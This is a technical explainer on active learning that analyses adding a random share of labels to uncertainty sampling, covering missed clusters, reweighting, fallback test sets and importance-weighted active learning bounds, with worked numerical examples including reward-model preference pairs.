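# Adding a random share to uncertainty-based selection of items for labeling

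## What it means to mix random and uncertain items

Active learning methods use a model trained on the labels collected so far to choose which unlabeled items people should label next. They matter when items are cheap and labels are expensive, as when a hospital has a million scans but money for only a thousand expert readings. The best-known method, uncertainty sampling, selects the items on which the current model is least sure. This can fail because the same model makes the predictions and estimates their uncertainty, and a poor model can be confident where it is wrong. One hedge is to spend part of the money on items drawn uniformly at random. The random share, r, is the fraction of all labels paid for that go to these randomly drawn items.

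Setting r to 1 gives passive learning, in which every item to be labeled is drawn at random. *Combining active learning suggestions* describes this as the most common way to build a training set, but it can waste a lot of money. Lewis and Gale (1994) gave the standard illustration in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Suppose one text in a thousand belongs to the class of interest and the budget covers 500 labels. A random sample will usually (about 61 percent of the time) contain only negative examples, so it can't be used to train a classifier.

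### The labeling loop

We start with a pool of N unlabeled items and a budget of B labels. Lewis and Gale, who introduced uncertainty sampling under that name, described it as a loop. They train a first model and apply it to every unlabeled item. A person labels the b items about which the model is least certain, and a new model is trained on all the labels so far. Selection, labeling and retraining then repeat for as long as the person is willing to continue. In their experiment, the pool was 319,463 newswire headlines, the first model had three positive examples to learn from, and each of 249 rounds added four labels, for a total of 999.

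Ideally b would be 1, so that each new label could inform the next choice. But scoring a large pool and retraining a large model after every label is rarely practical, and Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, describe batches as more realistic for large-scale collection. In a content-moderation experiment at OpenAI, reported in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored 500,000 items from production traffic in each round and sent about 2,000 of them for labeling.

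Those 500,000 items were themselves drawn at random from a larger stream of traffic, but they don't count as a random share because the draw only determined which items the model would score. An item with low uncertainty could still go unlabeled every time. Whether there is a random share depends on how scored items are chosen for labeling.

### Scoring uncertainty

For a classifier with two classes, let p(x) be the probability the model gives to one of them for item x. The model is least certain when p(x) is 1/2, so any measure of closeness to 1/2 will do. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use

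u(x) = 2 · min(p(x), 1 − p(x)),

which is 1 when p(x) = 0.5, falls to 0.2 at p(x) = 0.9 and to 0.02 at p(x) = 0.99. Other scores are in circulation: the probability of the likeliest class, the margin between the top two classes, the entropy of the whole distribution. With more than two classes they can disagree. With two they all put the items in the same order, so the choice between them makes no difference to a rule that simply takes the top of the list.

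Reward models need one more step. A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score the outputs of another model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, engineers often build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its final output layer with one that produces a single number. People rarely supply such numbers directly. They see two outputs for the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the two outputs with that label form a preference pair. The usual bridge from scores to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives output a the score s(a) and output b the score s(b), the predicted probability that a judge prefers a is

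P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(a) − s(b)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Substituting this probability for p(x) gives pairs an uncertainty score of 1 for a tie, about 0.54 for a gap of 1, and under 0.1 for a gap of 3. Uncertainty sampling for a reward model therefore means asking people to label pairs with nearly equal scores. One of the baseline selection rules in *CoAct* (2026) does this by taking from each batch the pairs with the lowest certainty under the Bradley-Terry model.

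Selecting the pairs with the largest predicted gap, rather than near-ties, is also defensible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also describes this rule, which assumes that people label such pairs more reliably. Near-ties can also be uninformative. In the linear version of the model that Liu and colleagues set out, the information in a comparison depends on how close the predicted probability is to 1/2 and on how much the two outputs differ in the features the model uses. Two almost identical answers get almost identical scores, so a rule that favors near-ties ranks them first even though the model learns very little from comparing them.

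The bottom of the list, where uncertainty is lowest, matters more in deciding whether to add a random share. An item with p(x) = 0.99 has an uncertainty of 0.02 whether the model is right or wrong about it. Lewis and Gale listed underestimated uncertainty among the theoretical failings of relying on a single classifier, along with biases from unrepresentative classifiers.

### Two ways to add randomness

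The simplest way to mix random and uncertain items is to split each batch of B labels. If r is the random share, rB labels go to items drawn uniformly from the pool and the other (1 − r)B go to the items with the highest uncertainty. If labeling takes several rounds, each round uses the same split.

Markov and colleagues used a version of this with three parallel streams. One was random, one contained items that the model scored above a threshold for some category of undesired content, and one contained items with scores closest to 0.5. They included the random stream to keep some fraction of the data consistent with the data the system receives in production. They then merged the streams and re-weighted the result by metadata to make it more varied, so an item's final chance of being labeled could depend on its metadata even if it came from the random stream.

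The other way does away with the two groups. Every item gets a selection probability, meaning its own chance of going to a labeler, and a coin flip with that probability decides. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use such flips for items that arrive one at a time, and their basic guarantee requires a probability floor: some constant p_min above zero below which no selection probability may fall. Zrnic and Candès get a floor by blending. Take a rule π(x) that is proportional to u(x) and scaled so that it spends B labels on average. Then use

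(1 − r) · π(x) + r · B/N.

(Their blending weight τ corresponds to r here.) The second term is the same for every item, so the floor is rB/N.

To compare the two, suppose the pool holds N = 100,000 items, the budget is B = 1,000 labels and r = 0.2. The pool is then a hundred times the budget, and *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) calls a gap of orders of magnitude standard in practice. The batch split selects 200 items at random and 800 by uncertainty, so each item has a chance of 200 in 100,000, or 0.002, of being drawn at random. (If the 800 are selected first, the chance is 0.00202 for each of the remaining 99,200 items.) The blended rule has a floor of 0.2 × 0.01, which is also 0.002.

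So the floors agree. Higher up, the two methods have little in common:

| Item | Selection probability, batch split | Selection probability, coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 800 most uncertain, with five times the average uncertainty | 1 | 0.042 |
| Average uncertainty | about 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Zero uncertainty | about 0.002 | 0.002 |

If the top 800 items each had five times the average uncertainty, the batch split would select all of them for labeling, while the coin flips would select about 34. A steeper function of u(x) would narrow the difference. Still, two teams that both report a random share of 0.2 may have very different training sets.

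With coin flips, the number of labels also varies, because the budget holds only on average. The variation is small. In the example, the standard deviation is at most about 32 labels, so a team that plans for 1,000 will rarely pay for more than 1,065. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also limits the overrun, using a general inequality that is much looser for a budget of this size. It gives 95 percent confidence that the overrun will not exceed about 390 labels.

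A random share is a fraction of the budget, while a probability floor is the minimum chance that each item is selected. In the example, they differ by a factor of N/B, or one hundred, so a random share of 0.2 gives a floor of only 0.002. A floor of 0.2 on a pool of 100,000 items would require at least 20,000 labels on average, twenty times the budget. Even passive learning, which spends the whole budget at random, has a floor of only 0.01. The two are easy to confuse because the theoretical literature states its guarantees in terms of the floor, p_min, while people who collect data talk about percentages of a batch.

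### The random starting set

A model must be trained on labeled items before it can score uncertainty, so most projects begin with some labeled items that were chosen without uncertainty scores. *Combining active learning suggestions* notes that in practice this normally means labeling a small random sample. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) includes this step in its formal definitions, as a warm-up set that comes from the same population as the pool and is available before the first round.

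The starting set is needed because uncertainty-based selection can do badly when labels are few. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) cites earlier work in which it did substantially worse than random selection at that stage, presumably because the model's uncertainty estimates were not yet reliable. *Model-Centric and Data-Centric Aspects of Active Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that an untrained image classifier may favor dark pictures, and reports that labeling 2,000 randomly chosen items first significantly improved the test accuracy an entropy-based rule later reached. The starting set need not be random. Lewis and Gale began with three known positives, and the OpenAI experiment began with 6,000 labeled examples from public data.

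The random share continues after that. On a fixed pool, labeling 200 random items and then 800 uncertain ones gives the same totals as the running example, which spreads its 200 random items over the rounds. But if the pool keeps changing, as production traffic does, only a recurring share samples the new material at random. Random labels collected in later rounds are also useful for checking the current model, because it has not trained on them.

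### What the random labels are for

People who add a random share may want any of three things from it, and these pull in different directions.

One benefit of the random share is that it can reach items that uncertainty sampling misses. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) describes how uncertainty sampling can leave some regions of the data without any labels, so that the classifier performs poorly while seeming very confident. This is a form of sampling bias, a difference between the labeled items and the population the model will be used on that comes from how the items were chosen. It also occurs in preference data, where active selection changes the distribution of comparisons (*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, 2026). Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 items in the example form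 a group that the model gets confidently wrong. The 800 uncertain picks may include none of them, while the 200 random picks will include ten on average. Ten labels in a thousand may not be enough to change the model.

The random share also makes reweighting possible. If an item's selection probability is known and above zero, its label can be weighted by one divided by that probability, so that the weighted labels represent the whole pool. A rule that takes only the most uncertain items gives all others a probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for their absence. With the floor in the example, the largest weight is 500, so a single label may represent 500 items. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) warns that such large weights can make estimates unstable. A floor that is adequate for reach may therefore be too low for reweighting.

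The last is a fair test set. Labels chosen for their difficulty misrepresent a model's performance. In a simulation by Kottke and colleagues, cross-validation on items close to the decision boundary strongly underestimated the classifier's true accuracy, because easy items, which are common in the real task, hardly appeared. According to *Active Testing* (2021), this kind of bias is far more harmful in testing than in training. Uniformly drawn items avoid it without weights, provided someone recorded which labels came from the random draw. This favors the batch split, because coin flips create no separate random group and the evaluation has to use the weights.

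With 200 random labels, a team could estimate an accuracy of 90 percent to within about four points either way. But a label that has been used to train the model no longer provides a fair test of it. Markov and colleagues avoided this conflict by using a separate validation set of about 5,500 production items. If a team has only the 1,000 labels of the example and holds back all 200 random ones for testing, it trains on the 800 uncertain items alone, so its training set has no random share. Working in rounds partly solves this by letting the team use random items for both purposes. In each round, the team tests the current model on the new random items, records the errors, and only then adds the items to the training set. However, the error rate always describes the model before its latest retraining, and each round's estimate rests on only a few labels.

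## How uncertainty sampling misses errors, and what unweighted random labels guarantee

The running example assumed a group of 5,000 confidently misclassified items. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) shows how ordinary uncertainty sampling can produce such a group and then never correct it. The paper's example is small enough to follow by hand, so readers can also use it to check what a random share would change.

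### Four groups on a line

Each item is a point on a line, and the points fall into four groups. The classifier predicts negative for every point to the left of a threshold and positive for every point to the right. It is least certain about the points closest to the threshold. The two thresholds that matter are the left one, in the gap between the first and second groups, and the middle one, halfway through the third group.

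| Group, from left to right | Share of data | True labels | Error from left threshold | Error from middle threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | all negative | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 5% | all positive | 0 | 5% |
| Third | 5% | left half negative, right half positive | 2.5% | 0 |
| Fourth | 45% | all positive | 0 | 0 |

No threshold gets everything right, and the best available error is the left threshold's 2.5 percent.

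The learner starts with a few random labels. Since the outer groups hold 90 percent of the data, ten random labels all come from those two groups about 35 percent of the time. In that case, the labels show only that the far left is negative and the far right is positive, so the learner puts its first threshold near the center, which in this layout is inside the third group. It next requests labels for the unlabeled points nearest the threshold, which are also in the third group. These labels help locate the place where that group turns from negative to positive, and the threshold settles there.

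Meanwhile the second group lies well to the left, where the model confidently predicts negative. No query ever goes there. The error stays at 5 percent however many labels the learner buys, which is why Dasgupta and Hsu call the method inconsistent. (In a finite pool the queries would eventually use up the third group. With 100,000 items, that takes 5,000 labels, five times the budget of the running example.)

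With a random share of 0.2, 200 of the 1,000 labels go to random items and 800 to items near the middle threshold. About ten of the random labels fall in the second group, and all ten differ from the model's predictions, so the error is now visible in the training data. But a learner that only minimizes training errors won't correct it. The middle threshold misclassifies those ten items. The left threshold misclassifies about five random items in the third group and roughly 400 of the 800 uncertain items, because half of the points around the middle threshold are negative. The learner therefore keeps the middle threshold, which is worse but makes about 10 training errors instead of about 405.

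If r is the random share of labels, the middle threshold misclassifies a fraction 0.05r of all labeled items, and the left threshold misclassifies 0.025r + (1 − r)/2. The left threshold therefore makes fewer errors only if r is above about 0.95. Importance weights would remove the need for such a large r, since they correct for the concentration of labels around the middle.

The timing of the random labels also matters, because the same 200 can determine which threshold the learner keeps if they come first, but may have no effect if they arrive gradually after many labels chosen for uncertainty. If the learner starts with 20 random labels, the left threshold makes fewer errors on them than the middle one about 48 percent of the time. If it starts with all 200, that rises to nearly 90 percent. Once the learner has adopted the left threshold, it keeps it, because its later queries fall at the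 facing edges of the first two groups, where its predictions are correct.

The failure in this toy example depends largely on the model's rigidity. A model that could change its prediction for the second group without changing it for the third would fit all 1,000 labels, and ten contradicting labels might be enough to correct it. The failure is also specific to plain uncertainty sampling, which relies on a single fitted model, and other selection rules can avoid it. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, describes a method that keeps every threshold consistent with the labels so far and queries the points on which those thresholds disagree. If the first labels come from the two outer groups, the remaining thresholds disagree about the second group, so the method doesn't miss it. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that a modified form of uncertainty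 sampling converges to the best predictor for linear models, under its own sampling scheme and assumptions about noise.

### Missed clusters in text

In real data the overlooked group might be a topic, a writing style or an entire class. The literature calls this the missed-cluster problem, and *DEUCE* (2025) credits Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen with discovering it in text classification, in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006). *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) reports that about a third of the relevant documents in a Reuters news collection were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

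The damage is to recall, the share of relevant documents that the classifier finds. In one news category, a classifier trained on all available labels had a recall of 77 percent, while one trained with uncertainty sampling had reached only 54 percent after 200 rounds. The second classifier's precision was 83 percent, so someone who checked only the documents it marked as relevant would find few errors.

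That category was a bad case. Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried to remedy it by selecting, after the first 50 rounds, only documents that contained at least one of ten terms typical of the labeled set. Recall in that category rose by a relative 28 percent, but the average gain over 43 categories was 5.1 percent. The remedy made no difference in the smallest categories and was slightly harmful in the three largest.

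*On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (Tomanek, Laws and colleagues, 2009) tracks a missed class from round to round. The task was to find names of certain kinds in text, using a corpus built so that a rare kind never shared a sentence with a common one. The learner started with 20 sentences that contained neither kind. It missed the rare class for more than 4,000 words when it selected single words for labeling, and for almost 30,000 words when it selected whole sentences. Throughout these delays, the model was highly confident in its wrong predictions about the rare names.

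The model then recovered, largely by accident. It occasionally classified a rare name as the common class with low confidence, and so selected it for labeling. Those labels lowered its confidence about similar names, so it selected more of them, and accuracy on the rare class rose steeply. In the theoretical extreme, uncertainty sampling never queries such items, but in practice it may just take a long time to reach them. That delay matters if the labeling budget runs out first.

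The effect was also weaker in natural text. In a biomedical corpus where the two kinds of name often shared a sentence, selecting whole sentences largely avoided it, because a sentence chosen for one kind often contained the other too. This provided some exploration by accident, whereas a random share provides it whether or not the classes occur together.

### The chance of finding a group

The first guarantee concerns discovery. Let a group make up a share q of the pool. One random label misses it with probability 1 − q, and m independent random labels all miss it with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance of hitting the group at least once is therefore

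1 − (1 − q)^m.

Sampling without replacement from a finite pool makes the chance slightly higher. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so it holds however wrong or overconfident the model is.

| Group's share of the pool | Expected hits in 200 random labels | Chance of at least one hit | Random labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% | about 60 |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | about 300 |
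| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | about 3,000 |

For small groups, the last column is close to 3/q. The chance of discovery depends on r only through the number of random labels, m = rB. A random share of 0.02 in a budget of 10,000 gives the same chance as a share of 0.2 in a budget of 1,000. A team with a large budget can therefore use a much smaller percentage, but a small budget may not be enough even if every label is random. In the running example, a 95 percent chance of hitting a group of 0.1 percent would require three times the whole budget.

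One hit may not be enough. With 200 random labels and a group that makes up 1 percent of the pool, the chance of five or more hits is only about 5 percent. If a single surprising label makes the model less certain about neighboring items, uncertainty sampling can then select them, as it did in the later rounds of the experiment by Tomanek and colleagues. If the model barely reacts, or can't adjust to the group without losing accuracy elsewhere, finding the error doesn't correct the model's errors on the rest of the group.

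Random search is also slow compared with methods that use the structure of the pool. Dasgupta and Hsu tested this on 43,500 records from seven classes, the smallest of which made up 0.014 percent of the data. Random sampling needed over 8,000 labels on average to find every class. This fits the formula, which gives an expected wait of 1/0.00014, or about 7,000 labels, for the smallest class alone. Their method needed 880. It arranges the unlabeled items in a tree of clusters, then draws random items within clusters, sampling less from those whose labels have all agreed so far. It still samples these clusters occasionally, in case the agreement was luck. The gain depends on the clusters roughly matching the classes, while the formula for random labels has no such condition. People who know what a rare class looks like can also search for examples directly. Langford, in *Active Learning*, cites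 work in which adding examples found this way helped.

### A ceiling on the error

The second guarantee is about the model that comes out of training. When a share r of the training labels is random, the training distribution contains the population with weight r. (For now the population is the pool.) Write L_P for a model's average loss on the population, L_U for its loss on items like those that uncertainty sampling picked, and L_M for its loss on the mix. Then

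L_M = r · L_P + (1 − r) · L_U.

Losses are never negative, so the second term can only add to the total. Dropping it leaves L_M ≥ r · L_P, or

L_P ≤ L_M / r.

If the error on the mix is 2 percent and the random share r is 0.2, the population error can be at most 10 percent. It reaches 10 percent when the model is right on every uncertain pick and makes all its mistakes on the random items. With r = 0.05, the same error on the mix would allow a population error of up to 40 percent, and without a random share it would put no limit on the population error.

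L_M here is the expected loss on fresh items from the mix, which can be much higher than the training loss. A large network that has memorized its 1,000 labels has a training error of zero, and dividing zero by r gives no information about new items. The bound is useful for explaining what unweighted training can and can't achieve. It isn't a good way to measure a model, because anyone with fresh random labels can measure L_P directly.

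The population error is at most 1/r times the error on the mix, so uneven selection does little harm when the mixed error is tiny. Suppose some model in the class being trained fits nearly everything, including the uncertain items, with an expected error of 0.1 percent on the mix. If r is 0.2, a learner that reaches that error has a population error of at most 0.5 percent. If a perfect model exists and the learner drives the mixed error to zero, the population error is also zero.

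The four-group example shows what happens when no such model exists. At r = 0.2, the middle threshold has a mixed error of only 0.2 × 5 percent = 1 percent, because it gets the uncertain picks right. The bound allows a population error of up to 5 percent, which is exactly the middle threshold's population error. The left threshold has a mixed error of about 40 percent. Unweighted training therefore picks the middle threshold, and the guarantee holds, although a threshold with half the population error was available.

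Preference data are harder to handle because the labels themselves are uncertain. A reward model usually trains on the logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed choice. On a true tie, where judges split evenly, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69. If 80 percent of the labels come from such pairs, they alone add 0.55 to the mixed loss, and dividing by 0.2 gives a ceiling of about 2.8. That ceiling is useless, because a model that gives every pair a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on any data.

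The argument does work for excess loss, which is the expected loss on an item minus the lowest expected loss that any prediction could achieve given how often judges choose each output. Excess loss is never negative, so the same division by r applies to it. If the model class contains something close to the true choice probabilities, unweighted training can bring the excess loss on the mix close to zero, and then the excess loss on the population is small as well.

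This depends on the fact that choosing items by their features changes which items people label but not the distribution of labels for a given item, as the blog post *Training data bias caused by active learning* explains. If two judges in three prefer the first of two answers, they do so whether the pair came from the random draw or from the uncertain list. A flexible enough classifier therefore approaches the best possible error without any correction, provided the labeled data keep covering the whole population. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) warns that the unweighted training loss is a biased estimate of the loss on the target population and that the model minimizing it may do poorly there. Both statements are correct, because the bias does little harm if one model is close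 to best everywhere but can do a lot if the learner has to give up accuracy in one region to gain it in another.

It is less clear whether weights help a flexible model with limited data. The blog post argues that a weighted classifier should converge faster. In simulations for *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), an unweighted model sometimes beat weighted ones even when the correct weights were known. The paper also gives conditions under which no correction is needed. Much of that theory depends on how large the ratio between the population and the training distribution can get. A random share caps this ratio at 1/r, or 5 in the running example.

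### Falling back on the random labels

The third guarantee holds even if training on the mixed data doesn't help. A team sets aside some of its random labels as a test set. It trains one model on all the remaining labels, both random and chosen by uncertainty sampling, and another on only the remaining random labels, as passive learning would. The team keeps whichever model makes fewer errors on the test set.

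In the running example, the 200 random labels might be split into 100 for training and 100 for testing. The mixed model then trains on 900 labels and the fallback model on 100. If the uncertain labels helped, the mixed model should do better on the test set. The test may also reveal if they pulled the mixed model toward something like the middle threshold. Either way, the result is about as good as passive learning with 100 labels, minus some loss from the chance of picking the wrong model.

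That allowance depends on how often the two models disagree, since items on which they agree can't show which is better. If they disagree on 10 percent of the population, the difference between their error rates measured on 100 test labels has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the mixed model is worse by more than about 5 points, the team will choose it by mistake less than 5 percent of the time. A smaller disadvantage can easily go undetected. Without an assumption about disagreement, a general bound gives the same confidence only for a gap of about 25 points, so 100 labels give a weak guarantee in the worst case and a moderate one in practice.

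In the four-group example, suppose the mixed model has settled on the middle threshold. With 100 random training labels, the fallback model has about a 77 percent chance of choosing the left threshold, which is better. The left threshold must then also make fewer errors on the 100 test labels, which again has about a 77 percent chance, so the team ends up with it in roughly 59 percent of cases. Under plain mixing at r = 0.2, a learner already stuck at the middle threshold would almost never reach the left one.

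The test labels have to be random. Schütze and colleagues found evidence that no general and efficient method can both remove the bias of an actively selected training set and tell which classes the classifier has learned. Random labels avoid that problem. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes an accuracy estimate based on randomly sampled documents as unbiased but high in variance. The team must keep these test labels out of every round of training.

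The fallback protects only against doing worse than passive learning with the random labels left for training, here 100. Passive learning with the full 1,000 labels could be far better, and the argument doesn't rule out doing worse than that. To promise something close to full passive learning, a team would have to choose most of its labels at random, leaving few for uncertainty sampling.

The random labels also help teams that expect to change models. van Tulder (2012), in *Sample reusability in importance-weighted active learning*, argues that every active strategy must undersample some parts of the data, so a different classifier that depends on those parts may learn more from a random sample of the same size. Because the random labels were chosen independently of the old model, a team can train and test any later model on them.

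### Rare groups, wrong labels and the wrong pool

These guarantees concern average error over the population, which can hide errors in a small group. A model with a population error of 1 percent could be wrong on every item in a group that makes up 1 percent of the pool. The fallback test can miss the same group, because a test set of 100 random labels contains none of its items 37 percent of the time. The choice between the two models may then ignore the group. If the group is important (say, the few prompts on which a bad answer could injure someone), it needs its own quota of labels.

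Random selection also doesn't make the labels more accurate. Suppose labelers flip each binary label with probability η, regardless of the item. A model with true error e then has a measured error of η + (1 − 2η)e. The better of two models still has the lower measured error on average, but the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. At η = 0.25, the gap halves, and a team needs about four times as many test labels to detect it.

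Systematic labeling mistakes are worse. If judges pick the longer answer whenever a topic bores them, random labels on that topic will reflect the same habit. Each such item still counts as a hit in the discovery formula, but its label teaches the model the wrong preference. The model that best learned the habit would then score highest on the test set, and more random labels from the same judges would only increase confidence in that result.

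The last assumption is that the pool resembles the data the model will receive in deployment. If the most underrepresented kind of item is k times as common in deployment as in the pool, the ceiling on the deployment error rises from L_M/r to k · L_M/r. For example, if that kind makes up 1 percent of the pool and 10 percent of deployment traffic, k is 10 and the earlier ceiling of 10 percent rises to 100 percent. If a kind of request is missing from the pool, k is infinite and random sampling can't select it, however large the random share. The team has to add new items to the pool before drawing from it again.

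## Worst-case guarantees from importance-weighted active learning

Importance weights correct for the uneven selection that misled the learner in the four-group example. Beygelzimer and colleagues built the importance-weighted active learning algorithm (IWAL) around them. They proved that, with a probability floor, IWAL converges to the best model in its class for any data distribution, even if every model in the class makes mistakes (the agnostic setting). This guarantee requires extra labels, and the available bounds on the increase differ widely. For the running example, the first bound below gives a factor of 500,000, and a sharper argument reduces it to about 5.

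### The algorithm and its weights

IWAL handles items one at a time:

1. The learner sees an unlabeled item x_t.
2. It computes a selection probability p_t from that item and from everything it has seen so far. It can't use the item's own label, which it doesn't have yet.
3. It flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p_t.
4. On heads, it buys the label y_t and stores the item with weight 1/p_t. On tails, it stores nothing.
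5. It picks the model with the lowest total weighted loss on the stored items.

After T items, the weighted loss of a model h is

L_T(h) = (1/T) · Σ (Q_t / p_t) · l(h(x_t), y_t),

where Q_t is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and l is a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all T items and the division is by T, the number of items seen, which can be far larger than the number of labels.

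This estimate is unbiased. An item with a selection probability of 0.002 adds nothing to the sum in 998 cases out of 1,000, and 500 times its loss in the other two. Since 0.002 × 500 = 1, it adds exactly its own loss on average. The same is true for any p_t above zero, so L_T(h) averaged over the coin flips is the mean loss on all T items, including those that nobody labeled. If the items are random draws from the population, its expected value is the population loss L(h). In the four-group example, a learner with enough weighted labels therefore picks the left threshold.

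### The bound with a fixed floor

How many labels are enough depends on how far L_T(h) can stray from L(h). Theorem 1 of Beygelzimer and colleagues covers any selection rule that never lets p_t fall below p_min. If the class contains |H| models, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

|L_T(h) − L(h)| ≤ (√2 / p_min) · √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / T ).

The right side shrinks to zero as T grows, so the model with the lowest weighted loss approaches the best one in the class. The restriction to a finite class is only for simplicity.

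The proof handles each model h separately. The weighted loss on each item minus L(h) has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, even though p_t may depend on earlier labels. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value is always its current value. Each step is at most 1/p_min in size, because the largest weight is 1/p_min and the loss is at most 1. By Azuma's inequality, a martingale with steps of at most c has a chance below 2e^(−λ²/2) of ending more than λc√T from its start after T steps. Setting c to 1/p_min, dividing by T and adding up the failure probabilities of the |H| models gives the theorem.

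For a fixed accuracy, T has to grow with 1/p_min². Beygelzimer and colleagues compare this with a standard bound for supervised learning and conclude that the method needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels. (Using Hoeffding's inequality for the comparison would make the constant 4, a minor difference.) The factor is 8 for a floor p_min of 0.5, 200 for a floor of 0.1, and 500,000 for the floor of 0.002 in the running example.

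That last figure, 500,000, is too high to use for a labeling budget, for two reasons. First, it counts every item seen, but the learner in the running example buys labels for only 1 percent of them, which alone reduces the figure to 5,000. Second, Azuma's inequality accounts only for the largest possible step. A step of 500 is possible, but for an item at the floor it has only a 1 in 500 chance of happening.

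### The cost at equal budget

The variance takes account of how rare the large steps are. Suppose item i has loss l_i and selection probability p_i. Its weighted loss is l_i/p_i with probability p_i and zero otherwise, which has a variance of l_i² · (1/p_i − 1). With the blended rule from the first section, p_i is at least rB/N, so 1/p_i is at most N/(rB). The variance of the weighted mean loss over the pool is then at most

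(1 / (rB)) · (average of l_i²).

If passive learning uses the same kind of coin flips, with probability B/N for every item, its variance is close to (1/B) times the same average. So the mix has at most about 1/r times the variance of passive learning, and needs at most about 1/r times as many labels to match its precision. With r = 0.2 the factor is 5, so the 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of at least about 200. This is the number of random labels in the mix, so in the worst case the other 800 labels do not improve precision.

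The worst case occurs when all of a model's loss is on items at the floor, which are those with an uncertainty score of zero. For any other item, the variance relative to passive learning is roughly (B/N)/p_i, which is 1 for an item of average uncertainty and 0.24 for one with five times the average. If a model's errors fall only on items at the floor and items with five times the average uncertainty, the mix beats passive learning when fewer than about 16 percent of the errors are at the floor.

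The batch split does worse when the labels are weighted. In a single round, the 800 most uncertain items are always selected, so each has a weight of 1, while the 200 random items have a weight of 496 each. The uncertain labels therefore carry 0.8 percent of the total weight and can move a model's weighted error rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. Otherwise, weighted training on the batch split is passive learning with 200 labels. A team that wants to use weights and still benefit from the uncertain labels is better off with coin flips.

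Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2010) used the variance argument to prove a bound in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints*. Its leading term depends on the square root of 1/p_min, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 depends on 1/p_min itself. For one fixed model in the running example, at 95 percent confidence, the newer bound allows the weighted error rate to be off by up to about 39 percentage points. That is loose, but Theorem 1 allows about 430 points, which is too wide to give any information about an error rate.

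Better analysis can't remove the dependence on the floor altogether. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, studied learners that receive m items, some of them labeled under a known selection rule whose lowest probability is q_0. They constructed problems with a best error rate of ν on which plain minimization of the weighted error does badly. With probability at least 1/100, the chosen model's error exceeds ν by at least

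1/(m·q_0) + √( ν / (m·q_0) ).

In the blended rule, m·q_0 = N · rB/N = rB, the number of random labels. The excess should therefore be about as large as with passive learning on the random labels alone.

Yan and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a penalty that favors models whose weighted loss varies less, and the other drops labels whose weight exceeds a threshold. The second fits poorly with a random share, because the labels with the largest weights are the random ones from regions where the model was confident. In the running example, with 1,000 candidate models and δ = 0.05, their threshold formula would have the learner discard labels of weight 500 whenever less than about 10 percent of the pool carries that weight. If the 5,000 confidently misclassified items were the only ones at the floor, the learner would discard every label that exposed the error.

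### Choosing labels by disagreement, without a floor

When a learner compares two models, only the difference between their losses matters. An item on which both have the same loss adds nothing to that difference, so it doesn't need a label. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this in a rule called loss-weighting, which sets no fixed minimum on the probability of labeling an item.

The learner keeps a set H_t of candidate models, which at first is the whole class. After t items it drops every candidate whose weighted loss exceeds the lowest one by more than

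Δ_t = √( (8/t) · ln(2t(t+1)|H|²/δ) ).

For a new item x_t, the selection probability is the largest difference in loss between any two remaining candidates f and g, under whichever label y makes that difference largest:

p_t = max [ l(f(x_t), y) − l(g(x_t), y) ].

If the loss counts errors, p_t is 1 when any two candidate models disagree about the item and 0 when they all agree. Graded losses give values in between. The learner can therefore request a label even when its current model is confident, as long as another model that fits the data nearly as well would predict something else.

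The rule needs no floor on p_t because the losses of two candidates on an item differ by at most p_t. Dividing by p_t makes that difference at most 1, so the steps of the martingale stay small even when p_t is tiny. Theorem 2 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never drops the best model in the class, and after T items it returns a model whose population loss is within 2Δ_(T−1) of the best. A passive learner that obtained all T labels would have a guarantee of the same general form.

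This fallback is much stronger than that of the mix, which in the worst case is only as useful as a fraction r of its labels. But loss-weighting can't be held to a fixed budget, because the data determine how many labels it requests, and it is slow to rule models out. For a class of 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, Δ_t is still about 0.50 after 1,000 items, so the learner has dropped only models whose weighted error rate is at least 50 percentage points above the lowest. With a budget of 1,000 labels, it could run out before excluding many models. After 100,000 items, the chosen model is guaranteed to be within about 11 points of the best.

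### How noise limits the savings

Theorem 7 gives an upper limit on what loss-weighting spends. The expected number of labels it buys among the first T items is at most

4θ · K · ( L*·T + O(√(T · ln(|H|T/δ))) ).

L* is the lowest population loss of any model in the class. The O(·) leaves out a constant factor.

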